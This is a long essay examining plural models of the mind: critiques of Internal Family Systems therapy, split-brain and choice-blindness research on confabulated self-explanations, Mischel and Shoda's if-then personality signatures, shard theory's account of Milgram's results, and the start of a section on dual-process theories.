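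Unburdening also has a simpler explanation. Ally and colleagues describe it as a form of imaginal exposure, in which a person revisits a frightening memory in safety, and exposure is a standard treatment for PTSD. A practitioner who replied to Brownstone and colleagues' article defended IFS by arguing that it changes memories through the same process as EMDR, a trauma therapy in which patients recall a memory while moving their eyes from side to side. This may be a good reason to think IFS works, but it also makes the parts seem optional, because EMDR doesn't use them.

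Tobiasz Veltz (2025), in *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention on PTSD*, pooled four studies of online IFS groups, with 76 participants, and expected intrusive memories and avoidance to improve most. Instead, all four clusters of PTSD symptoms improved by similar amounts, as they do in CBT and EMDR. The estimates were imprecise, but so far they show no pattern of improvement specific to IFS.

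To test whether talking about parts makes the therapy more effective, researchers would have to vary only that talk. Two groups could have the same therapists, hours, compassion exercises and exposure to memories. In one group the therapists would speak of parts with intentions, and in the other they would speak only of thoughts, feelings and habits. If both groups did equally well, the talk of parts would be unnecessary. If the first group did better, that still wouldn't prove that parts exist, since patients may just find it easier to feel compassion for an imagined child than for a habit.

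Testing the theory itself requires predictions about the parts. According to IFS, a firefighter binges because an exile is in pain. Treating the exile should reduce the bingeing, while stopping only the bingeing should leave the exile in pain and activate another firefighter. A trial could randomize whether to treat the pain or the bingeing first and measure both every week. Researchers could also have two therapists separately interview the same patient, before the patient has learned any IFS vocabulary, and see whether they find the same parts. The trials so far have mostly measured symptoms and general traits such as self-compassion, so they provide little evidence about whether parts are inborn personalities, as Schwartz claims, learned shards, or nonexistent.

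Some IFS writing makes the theory harder to test. Schwartz holds that there are no bad parts, and a suicidal or murderous impulse with no protective purpose would seem to be evidence against this. But Robert Falconer's book *The Others Within Us* deals with "unattached burdens", harmful presences in a person that are not parts. Schwartz wrote the foreword, in which he describes directing a suicidal client to ask "the light" to take one away. Since any such impulse can be attributed to an unattached burden instead of a part, none could refute the claim that there are no bad parts.

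### Suggestion, false memories and severe illness

A therapist who asks what a part is afraid of has already implied that there is a part and that it is afraid. Alexander's *What Is Going On In IFS?*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a part that appears as a snake called Sabby, who has been protecting a client from heartbreak since their last breakup. The client is supposed to hear Sabby's answers as if in a trance, and to discover whether Sabby accepts a bargain rather than decide it for her. It is hard to see how the client could tell discovering from deciding. Popper and Grünbaum's worry about suggestion in psychoanalysis applies at least as strongly here.

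A false memory of abuse can wreck a family. Brownstone and colleagues report that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories, and suspect that dividing the self into parts may make it harder for a person to tell what really happened. A lawsuit is only an allegation, and the risk is not unique to IFS. *New Research Highlights Potential Harms of Therapy* (Sears, 2026) describes recent work on how trauma-focused therapy in general may reinforce false memories.

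In October 2025, New York Magazine published an investigation of IFS that dwelt on the Castlewood Treatment Center. The magazine called the model pseudoscientific. According to the page *Internal Family Systems Model* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the magazine also alleged that work with parts can destabilise people with complex trauma if therapists get past their defences too quickly. The IFS Institute replied in its *Response to New York Magazine Article* that the bullying and sexualised behaviour alleged at Castlewood were contrary to IFS principles. It added that Mark Schwartz, who ran the centre, is not related to Richard Schwartz, who trained staff there and sat in on some patients' sessions but was never named in the lawsuits.

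The institute also stated that IFS does not accept recovered memories as fact until there is evidence to corroborate them. That is a sensible rule for therapists, but it may do less for clients, who spend the session immersed in a vivid scene and could come away believing it whatever the therapist thinks. According to DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discussed a related worry in Vox in February 2026, that IFS might "epistemically harm" clients as well as help them.

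Brownstone and colleagues worry most about people with psychosis, who already have trouble telling what is real. Based on their own work in hospitals and private practice, they think some therapists are using IFS with these patients, and they fear that encouraging them to split themselves into parts could disorganise them further. They have a similar fear for people with dissociative disorders, whose treatment usually aims to join separated states of mind. These concerns are clinical impressions, without figures for how often harm occurs.

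Several IFS practitioners who commented on the article largely agreed. Joanne Twombly, who has written a book on using IFS with dissociation, called it "majorly concerning" that some in the field think standard IFS suits every diagnosis and that clients need no coping skills first. Another said IFS had helped patients who were stuck in EMDR, but urged great caution with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and dissociative identity disorder. Ally and colleagues reported no adverse events in their November 2026 study, which included some patients with bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. But the study had only 30 patients, all under the care of a clinic, and existing IFS trials have excluded people with psychosis.

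## Split-brain patients and invented explanations of one's own behaviour

IFS therapists learn about their clients' parts mostly by asking the clients. The answers are hard to check, because nobody else knows for certain what caused the client's behaviour either. Experiments on split-brain patients avoid this problem because the experimenter controls what information reaches each half of the patient's brain, and can therefore know why a patient did something when the patient doesn't.

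### The operation and the early experiments

The brain's two hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The first patients seemed much the same after the operation, and for about two decades many researchers believed that the surgery had little effect on the mind.

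Roger Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga found otherwise at Caltech in the 1960s by testing one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere receives images from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In a typical test, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while a word or picture appears briefly to one side. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) showed each word for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short a time for the patient to look directly at it.

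Patients could easily name a picture shown on the right, which reached the left hemisphere. When the picture was on the left, they usually said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the matching object. Touch gave similar results. According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a patient with closed eyes can't name a comb held in the left hand, but runs it through their hair when asked to use it.

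One patient, Joe, seemed to play a guessing game with himself. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud what it was, and his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number until he got it right. This looks like two people communicating, but *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) suggests that Joe may have known the digit all along and just used the game to help him find the word for it.

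### A boy with two career plans

For plural models, whether the hemispheres can have different aims matters more than whether they can hold different information. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain should not count as a split mind until someone showed that each half had its own way of valuing events and setting goals. LeDoux and colleagues tried to meet this standard with a boy known as P.S. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it could process far more language than the right hemispheres of earlier patients, and he could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters.

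The experimenters asked P.S. questions with a key word missing, and showed the missing word only to his right hemisphere. When they asked what job he would pick, he spelled out "automobile race", mostly with his left hand. When they asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." He also rated 16 words from good to bad with each hemisphere, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. In a second test about a month later, the two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words. P.S. was calm that day, but he had been hard to manage on a day when the ratings differed.

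If these answers mean what they seem to, P.S. had something close to two subagents. But many boys with intact brains would choose to be racing drivers and expect to be draftsmen, so the two answers need not come from different sets of goals. The rating tests used different words and scales, which might explain why the hemispheres agreed more the second time. With so few sessions, the link between disagreement and bad behaviour could easily be chance. P.S. was also unusual in how much language his right hemisphere had developed, which may be because he had had severe seizures that began in his left hemisphere when he was about two. LeDoux and colleagues warned that their observations showed what is possible rather than what is normal.

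### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Researchers had tested split-brain patients for years before Gazzaniga and LeDoux thought to ask them why they had just done something with the left hand. Gazzaniga describes the most famous answer on a page hosted by The Planetary Society. The experimenters showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to point to the cards that matched what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

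Both choices were sensible, since the chicken went with the claw and the shovel went with the snow. When asked to explain them, the patient said he had picked the chicken because of the claw, and the shovel because "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

Only the left hemisphere could produce this answer, and it had no information about the snow. It did have information about the shovel because both hemispheres could see all the cards, as Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* points out. The patient immediately gave a reason that fitted the claw, the chicken and the shovel but was wrong, when he could have said that he didn't know why his left hand was pointing at a shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that builds an explanation of the person's behaviour from whatever information it has. Psychologists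 call a false explanation of this kind a confabulation if the person giving it doesn't intend to deceive.

In a similar example from Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, the experimenter shows the word "Walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient gets up and starts walking. When asked why, the patient says something like "I'm going into the house to get a Coke". More recently, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested a woman called TJ for *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. She couldn't copy a pattern of coloured blocks with her right hand, and after struggling for a while she said there was something wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns, so her vision can't have been the problem.

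Gazzaniga applies the idea to everyone. In an interview with Big Think, he describes the brain as perhaps thousands of systems that control behaviour, plus a "little narrator" that turns the result into a coherent story. Some evolutionary psychologists prefer to compare the narrator to a press secretary. Both comparisons make it sound like a homunculus, but its job is narrow enough that simpler processes could probably do it.

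The argument is weaker when it extends from patients to everyone else. In an intact brain, information about the snow would have reached the left hemisphere through the corpus callosum, and the man could have mentioned it. The case shows that when the real reason is unavailable, a person can invent one without noticing, but it doesn't show how often the real reason is unavailable to people who have not had the operation.

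### The dispute over unity

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else and say they feel the same as before surgery. This would be surprising if each patient were two people, one of them unable to speak. The textbook account also says that patients can respond to things on their left only with the left hand. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested this systematically in two patients and found it was not always true.

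The patients Pinto and colleagues tested could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, which is the standard result. But they could report, with either hand or in words, when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where it was. One patient was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they were on the left, and to words when they were on the right, however he responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent in control. On this view, the patient's experience is a little like watching a film with the sound out of sync.

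Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz replied the same year that two separate systems could produce the same results by giving each other cues. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) restates the argument. A tiny movement of the eyes or face in response to a picture on the left might let the left hemisphere register where the picture was, but would not let it identify the picture. In one of Pinto's experiments, a patient located pictures across the divide but failed to identify them.

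Pinto and colleagues objected that the patients pointed about as quickly whether or not the information had to cross between hemispheres, which left hardly any time for cues. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had been practising in the many years since their operations, and that Pinto's team had not reported how long the spoken answers took. Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard had shown in 1971 that such response times can reveal cueing. A patient called LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took steadily longer for larger ones. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out".

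Information can also get across in other ways, because the operation leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. This control of the same-side arm once nearly misled Gazzaniga. A patient saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. When the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire with a dog on top of it. Apparently each hemisphere had guided the hand in turn, and the two ideas were combined only in the drawing.

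Volz and colleagues still think there are two streams of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which split-brain patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both halves of the visual field, while people with intact brains got no faster. The two hemispheres seem to have searched independently. But intact brains also run many processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously, so the hemispheres could search independently without being two minds.

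Pinto, Volz and Hillyard all co-wrote the 2020 review with de Haan and others. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle how many conscious agents a split brain contains. The review proposes a test that would be more useful for assessing plural models than another debate about consciousness. The patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner recorded activity in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres often chose differently, that would be good evidence of two decision processes. If they always agreed, one process might be deciding for both, or they might still be exchanging information through the deeper connections.

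### How little connection is enough

Surgeons now rarely cut the whole corpus callosum, and the patients whom Sperry and Gazzaniga made famous are old or dead. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues, including Volz and Gazzaniga, reported brain scans of a new group of adults who had had the surgery. They found that a complete cut severely disrupted coordination between the hemispheres. In one man, though, the surgeon had stopped early because of a problem with an artery and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, and his hemispheres were as well coordinated as those of healthy people.

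Bekir and colleagues gave the same man, BT, simple bedside tests and compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. BT's remaining fibres normally carry visual information, so the researchers expected him to fail the tests of touch. In one, the experimenter touched a finger on one of the blindfolded patient's hands, and the patient indicated the same finger on the other hand. BT was right all ten times. TJ, one of the three patients with a complete cut, was right 4 times out of 30, about what guessing would give, although she was right all 26 times when she only had to respond with the hand that was touched.

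The researchers take the failures of the three fully split patients as evidence against Pinto's claim that control of the body stays unified. These numbers are not enough to settle the matter.

Some of the tests had only three or four trials, and the patient NR counted as failing to name objects in his left hand although he named three out of five. The three patients had had their operations between six months and three years earlier, while Pinto's two had had theirs decades earlier. According to Discover, Pinto's team accepted that patients might find ways to reconnect the hemispheres in that time. Both sets of results could be correct if patients slowly learn to pass information between the hemispheres.

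BT's recovery might also have taken time, since nobody tested him until almost six years after his operation. Researchers later enlarged the group to eight patients. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, they note that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated on scans after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour showed a disconnection.

BT is an awkward case for plural models. If a centimetre of fibres is enough to make two hemispheres work as one, the hemispheres of an intact brain, which have the whole bundle, are unlikely to be separate agents with their own plans. The surgery may create the division seen in the experiments. An intact mind could still have many parts, but there is no reason to expect them to be divided by hemisphere.

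### Stockings and photographs

Research in social psychology suggests that people with intact brains also invent reasons for their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their behaviour instead of observing them. They base these inferences on common ideas about why people choose things, such as that a shopper picks stockings for the quality of the knit.

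The result shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced, so it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that the article was among the most cited in the study of consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a remedy.

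In the first of these, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter put both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. Participants then picked it up and, on some trials, explained their choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

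Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. The total rose to at most 26 per cent when the researchers included swaps that people identified only once they knew about the trick. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap. When the same laboratory tried the trick with jams and teas, people caught no more than half of the swaps, even between tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

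Most people explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted the face originally chosen, as when someone shown a solemn face said they had picked her because she smiled. Many, such as a remark that she had a nice face, would have suited either photograph.

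The setting made mistakes easy. Participants had no reason to distrust the experimenter and little reason to care which stranger they had picked, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them. Someone holding the wrong photograph may also have truthfully described what was attractive in the face in front of them, instead of explaining their original choice. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people usually invent their reasons, but it does show that an explanation can be confident and detailed without being true.

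### Self-reports as evidence about parts

People usually explain what they do as if one person had considered everything and decided. The man with the shovel explained two choices this way, even though they came from different information in different hemispheres. People can give a unified explanation whether or not the decision process was unified, so the explanation is weak evidence that it was. The fact that most people feel like one person is therefore also a weak objection to plural models.

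Reports of parts are no more reliable than other explanations people give of their own behaviour. If people explain themselves partly by what seems plausible, then clients who have spent months in IFS will find it plausible that a protector made them agree to another favour. They may be right, but a client who says that the people-pleasing part is afraid of an angry boss could be just as sincere and specific if the real cause were tiredness or habit. Researchers could try a version of the photograph trick by reading clients a slightly altered account of what a part said the week before. If clients accepted the altered version and elaborated on it, the original account would look less like an observation.

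Shard theory depends less on introspection than IFS does, because its definition of a shard doesn't require people to know about their shards. But its everyday examples do rely on introspection. Udell's explanation of why someone turns down a law school accepts the person's stated fear of becoming egotistical as the real reason and divides it among shards, so if the stated reason is wrong, the shards are wrong too.

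Some self-reports are accurate. LB's claim that he counted silently fits the experimenters' timings, which showed that he took longer over larger numbers. He was also describing something he had just done deliberately, which is easier than working out why one face appeals more than another. Claims about parts of the mind need a similar check. If a shopper says a weakness for sweets takes over at the shelf, an observer can at least record whether the shopper buys more sweets there than when ordering from a list at home.

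## Observed behaviour across situations and if-then personality signatures

In the 1920s many American schools taught a "Children's Morality Code" of ten laws, including self-control, reliability and truth. The code treated honesty as a quality that a child has to a greater or lesser degree and carries into every situation. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this idea by giving schoolchildren chances to cheat. Their work was part of the Character Education Inquiry, which ran from 1924 to 1929 at Teachers College, Columbia University, with money from John D. Rockefeller, according to ASCD's *In Search of Effective Character Education*.

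May had already tried some tests on 245 pupils at a school in Manhattan. Time's *Cheater Children* reported that 3 per cent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that it was almost impossible, and that the cheaters passed notes once the teachers left the room. More surprisingly, Hartshorne and May's 1928 results showed that different children cheated on different tests. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the pupils' answers before letting them mark their own papers, to see who changed an answer. A child who cheated there might be honest in a game or with money. *Moral Character* (2025) puts the correlation between honesty in any two situations at only about 0.20.

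Correlations run from -1 to 1, and at 0 one measurement does not help predict the other. If half the children cheat on each of two tests and the correlation is 0.20, then 60 per cent of those who cheat on the first test will also cheat on the second, compared with 40 per cent of those who were honest.

The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed many such studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He argued that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between behaviour and a personality score, seldom exceed 0.30. Some psychologists concluded that traits such as honesty don't exist and that situations determine what people do. The debate lasted more than two decades. In 1973 Mischel complained that people had misunderstood the book to imply that individuals "show no consistencies" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*,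 2016).

### What averages can and can't recover

Seymour Epstein replied for the trait theorists that a single act is too unreliable to measure a trait. Whether a child cheats on a given test depends partly on how hard it is and who is sitting nearby. Over many occasions, these influences tend to cancel out. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of *k* others at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), by a standard formula. With *r* at 0.20, the averages of ten tests would correlate at 2 / 2.8, or 0.71, and the averages of twenty at 0.83. Hartshorne and May's low figure is therefore compatible with lasting differences in honesty, although finding them would require observing each child many times.

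Records of daily life show the same contrast. Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, and found that single responses were rarely very consistent across situations while people's averages usually were. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day for a few weeks, such as how extraverted they were being on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than averages varied between people. Yet a person's average in one week correlated with their average in another at around 0.9. Fleeson concluded that the situationists had been right about behaviour at a given moment and the trait theorists about behaviour over time. Some of the stability may come from people's routines, since someone who teaches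 on Mondays and goes out with friends on Fridays will probably do so again the next week.

The two sides still describe the same numbers differently. David Funder's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* supposes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue for a driving licence. Fleeson thinks the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. With a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, Fleeson is closer to the truth in all but very small groups, though the most talkative person at the party is still the best single guess for the most talkative person elsewhere.

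Funder also questions whether such correlations are small. He and Daniel Ozer converted the results of three classic experiments on the power of situations into correlations and got values of about 0.40 or less. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in social psychology at 0.21. These figures are a fair reply to anyone who thinks situations explain nearly everything, but they don't settle whether personality or the situation matters more, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the situations.

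Newer studies also find more moral consistency than Hartshorne and May did. *Moral Character* describes a study in which students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Reports from different times on the same day correlated at 0.35 to 0.74, and averages from the two halves of the study at 0.66 to 0.97. In another study, coders judged snippets of recorded speech, and correlations were above 0.47 for behaviour such as empathy and blame. But the first study relied on the students' judgements of themselves, and the researchers in both studies, unlike Hartshorne and May, did not arrange different temptations for the same person.

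### Six weeks at a summer camp

An average of a person's behaviour leaves out when they do something. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares such an average to a description of climate. San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who knew only that could not forecast tomorrow's weather. Mischel and Shoda wanted to know whether the variations in a person's behaviour form a pattern.

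Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for if-then personality signatures among children aged 7 to 13 at a residential treatment camp, and published the results in 1994. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as the playground or woodwork. But if a boy is enjoying woodwork and someone laughs at his boat, his situation becomes very different even though the place and activity are the same. To find out which differences mattered to the children, the team asked campers and staff to tell them everything they knew about a particular child, and noted qualifications such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these depended on whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child.

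The team chose five situations. Three were unpleasant: another child teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, or an adult imposed a "time out" from the group's activity. In the other two, another child made a friendly approach or an adult gave praise. Since almost everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, the researchers compared each child with the camp's average for that situation. They then divided the occasions into two sets, made a profile of each child from each set, and correlated the two profiles. If the remaining variation between situations were only noise, these correlations would average about zero.

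| Behaviour | Average stability over all five situations | Over the three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

All four averages in the first column were statistically significant, but those for whining and friendly talk in the second column were not. Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because hardly any child hit someone after being praised.

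Mischel and Shoda call a stable pattern of this kind an if-then signature. Imagine two girls who each shout at someone on 12 of 40 occasions. The first shouts after 11 of 20 warnings from adults and 1 of 20 friendly approaches from other children, and the second does the reverse. A questionnaire about general aggression would give them the same score, but a counsellor who wanted less shouting should speak more gently to the first and tell the other children to give the second some space. Two real campers differed in a similar way. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than most when an adult gave a warning, and less so than most when another child was friendly. Child 28 was at their most aggressive when another child was friendly, but not especially aggressive when warned.

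The two profiles for Child 9 correlated at 0.89, and those for Child 28 at 0.49. Each profile has only five points, so about one child in fifty would reach 0.89 by chance, and about one in five would reach 0.49. The averages across the whole camp are much better evidence.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed a study in which observers recorded the conscientiousness of 63 Carleton College students in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their if-then profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who saw themselves as inconsistent were hardly stable. People who describe themselves as consistent may be noticing a stable pattern in how their behaviour varies between situations, and mistaking it for behaving the same way in all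 of them.

### Later tests of signatures

Researchers now mostly study signatures by messaging people during the day to ask about their situation and behaviour. *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) combined five such studies, with 952 people and 32,052 reports. It measured how strongly each person's state, such as sociability or anxiety, rose and fell with features of the situation. People differed substantially, but the measurements had an average reliability of only 0.47, and the differences were moderately stable over short periods, at 0.43. So signatures exist, but a few weeks of messages measure any one person's signature imprecisely.

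Kuper and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent links between these signatures and people's general traits. If that is right, nobody can work out a person's triggers from a personality test. But unreliable measurements weaken correlations, so the true links may be somewhat stronger.

In a study of 346 Australian professionals, Beckmann, Birney and colleagues also found that responses to situations were relatively stable, both at work and in more laboratory-like settings. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* (2022) examined how often and for how long 780 people used smartphone apps. After training on six days of a person's use, a computer model could identify that person more than a third of the time, compared with about one time in 780 for a random guess. People choose to open apps, though, so these patterns of use need not reflect triggers like those at the camp.

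Nearly all of this work relies on a single method, often self-report. A German research project that began in 2024, DFG's *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, aims to correct this weakness. With self-report, someone in a foul mood may describe a friendly meeting as hostile and themselves as irritable, so hostility would seem to trigger their irritability. The camp study avoided this problem because observers recorded both what the children did and what happened to them.

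### The cognitive-affective system

Mischel and Shoda explain signatures with a network of five kinds of mental units: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans a person can draw on. A link between two units makes one either activate or suppress the other. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and, more importantly, in how the units connect.

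They give the example of someone waiting for medical test results. Some detail of the situation activates the thought that their health is in danger, and also makes them anxious. The anxiety makes them look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the thought. The thought in turn activates a belief that nothing can be done, along with more anxiety and an expectation of the worst. Eventually defensive plans become active and the person acts on them. Another patient in the same situation might instead have a strong link from the thought of danger to a plan to ring the doctor.

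A situation in this theory includes moods, memories and imagined scenes as well as outside events, which is also how shard theorists use the word "context". An event's effect depends on what it means to the person. If someone spills milk on a boy in the cafeteria queue, he may take it as an accident or as teasing, and only the second interpretation activates his anger. This also explains how a man can be tender with a woman while courting her and coercive once they are together. Mischel and Shoda describe people highly sensitive to rejection, who may be unusually attentive to a partner they have not yet won or are about to lose, but controlling when the partner pays attention to someone else. The same network produces both behaviours, so both are part of the person's real personality.

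To check that such a network could produce signatures, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people with different links and exposed them to 15 situations. The average stability of the profiles was 0.66, though they point out that this figure depends on how much randomness the programmer puts in. Some simulated people also had higher overall levels of the behaviour than others, although the program contained no unit for a general tendency. Differences that look like broad traits can therefore come from many specific links. This also helps shard theory explain why people with such contextual values have such steady averages.

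The cognitive-affective system is a modest plural model. Its parts are beliefs, feelings and goals, not agents with competing plans, and Mischel and Shoda insist that the network works as a whole instead of as a set of separate tendencies. They describe conflict in terms of which units activate or suppress others. The psychologist John Johnson objected in 1999 that this only relabels common-sense ideas about beliefs and desires. His objection is fair for the list of units, which is familiar, but less fair for the camp results, because people did not already know from common sense how stable the profiles would be.

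### Obedience in Milgram's experiment

In Stanley Milgram's experiment, a participant tested a man in another room and was ordered to give him a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. Participants didn't know the shocks were fake. By 270 volts they could hear the man screaming and demanding to be let out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, 80 per cent went at least that far under pressure from the experimenter, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. In other versions, fewer people obeyed when the victim was closer or the experimenter was further away. Funder and Ozer put these two effects at correlations of 0.42 and 0.36. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.

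Shard theory offers a simple explanation of these results. Most people learned to obey with a parent or teacher present, so their obedience shard should be strongest when someone in charge is in the room. They learned to be kind mostly to people they could see and hear, so their kindness shard should be stronger when the victim is near. When two experimenters disagree, the obedience shard has no clear order to follow, and the kindness shard prevails. The one-third of participants who refused to go to the end in the standard version must have had a different balance between the two shards, presumably because they had different pasts.

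This is a retrodiction, since Milgram had described all these results by 1974, almost fifty years before Pope and Turner's essay. Rival explanations also fit the results. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and defying someone is certainly more embarrassing face to face than over the telephone. The cognitive-affective system can explain the results by the different thoughts and feelings that a nearby victim activates.

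A riskier test would use people who learned to obey in an unusual setting. When an experimenter leaves the room and gives instructions over a loudspeaker, obedience should drop less among people who have spent years taking orders by radio, such as taxi drivers, than among other people. Fear of embarrassment gives no obvious reason to expect this difference. The experiment could use a dull or mildly unpleasant task instead of electric shocks.

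### Where the triggers come from

The idea that situations activate different parts of a person's mind was well established long before shard theory. Mischel proposed most of the units in 1973, and the camp study showed that people's patterns of activation can be stable. The idea is older still if we include research on habits, which also depend on contextual cues.

Mischel and Shoda say much less about how a particular trigger forms. They attribute the network to a person's learning history, genes and temperament, and they note that many people who are sensitive to rejection grew up with family violence or rejection. But such a childhood might make one person controlling and another withdrawn, and the theory has no rule for predicting which. They come closest to one when they mention in passing that tender reunions after violent fights can reinforce a destructive relationship, which is very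 like a shard theorist's explanation.

A more definite account would have to explain cases like Child 28. Perhaps friendly approaches had often turned out to be tricks, so the child learned to expect one. Perhaps shouting had reliably made other children go away, and the relief strengthened the shouting. Or the child might have been irritable from birth and found company tiring. The second explanation fits shard theory best, because it attributes the behaviour to a reward that followed it in that context. The observers recorded what the child did for six weeks, but not the years of rewards before the camp, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

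Counsellors could test the second explanation by having a friendly child stay nearby when Child 28 shouts and leave when Child 28 asks politely to be left alone. If Child 28 learned to shout at friendly approaches because shouting brought relief from company, the shouting should become less common after those approaches, while Child 28's reactions to warnings and teasing should change much less. Any theory of reinforcement would predict the drop in shouting. How much the other reactions change matters more for shard theory, because it would show how specific the learning is to one situation.

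## Two systems of thinking and the experiments against a simple division

Mischel and Shoda's network has a unit for each of a person's beliefs, feelings, goals and plans. Dual-process theories, which are far better known, divide thinking into two kinds, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The distinction is ancient, but Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made it familiar to general readers.

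Kahneman called the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. In the strong form of the theory, each system has its own set of features that occur together. System 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious, handles many things at once and works by association. System 2 is slow, controlled and conscious, handles one thing at a time and follows rules. Some versions add that System 1 evolved early and resembles the minds of other animals, while System 2 is recent and distinctively human.

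Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a weaker form, although both had helped to spread the strong one. They write of two types of process instead of two systems, and they define each type by only a few features. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever something triggers it and uses hardly any working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets people suppose something without believing it. Speed, consciousness and the other features often accompany one type or the other, but they don't have to.

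### Cigarettes, millionaires and a bat

Much of the evidence comes from problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with a logical one. In experiments published in 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and cheap, non-addictive cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true but every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

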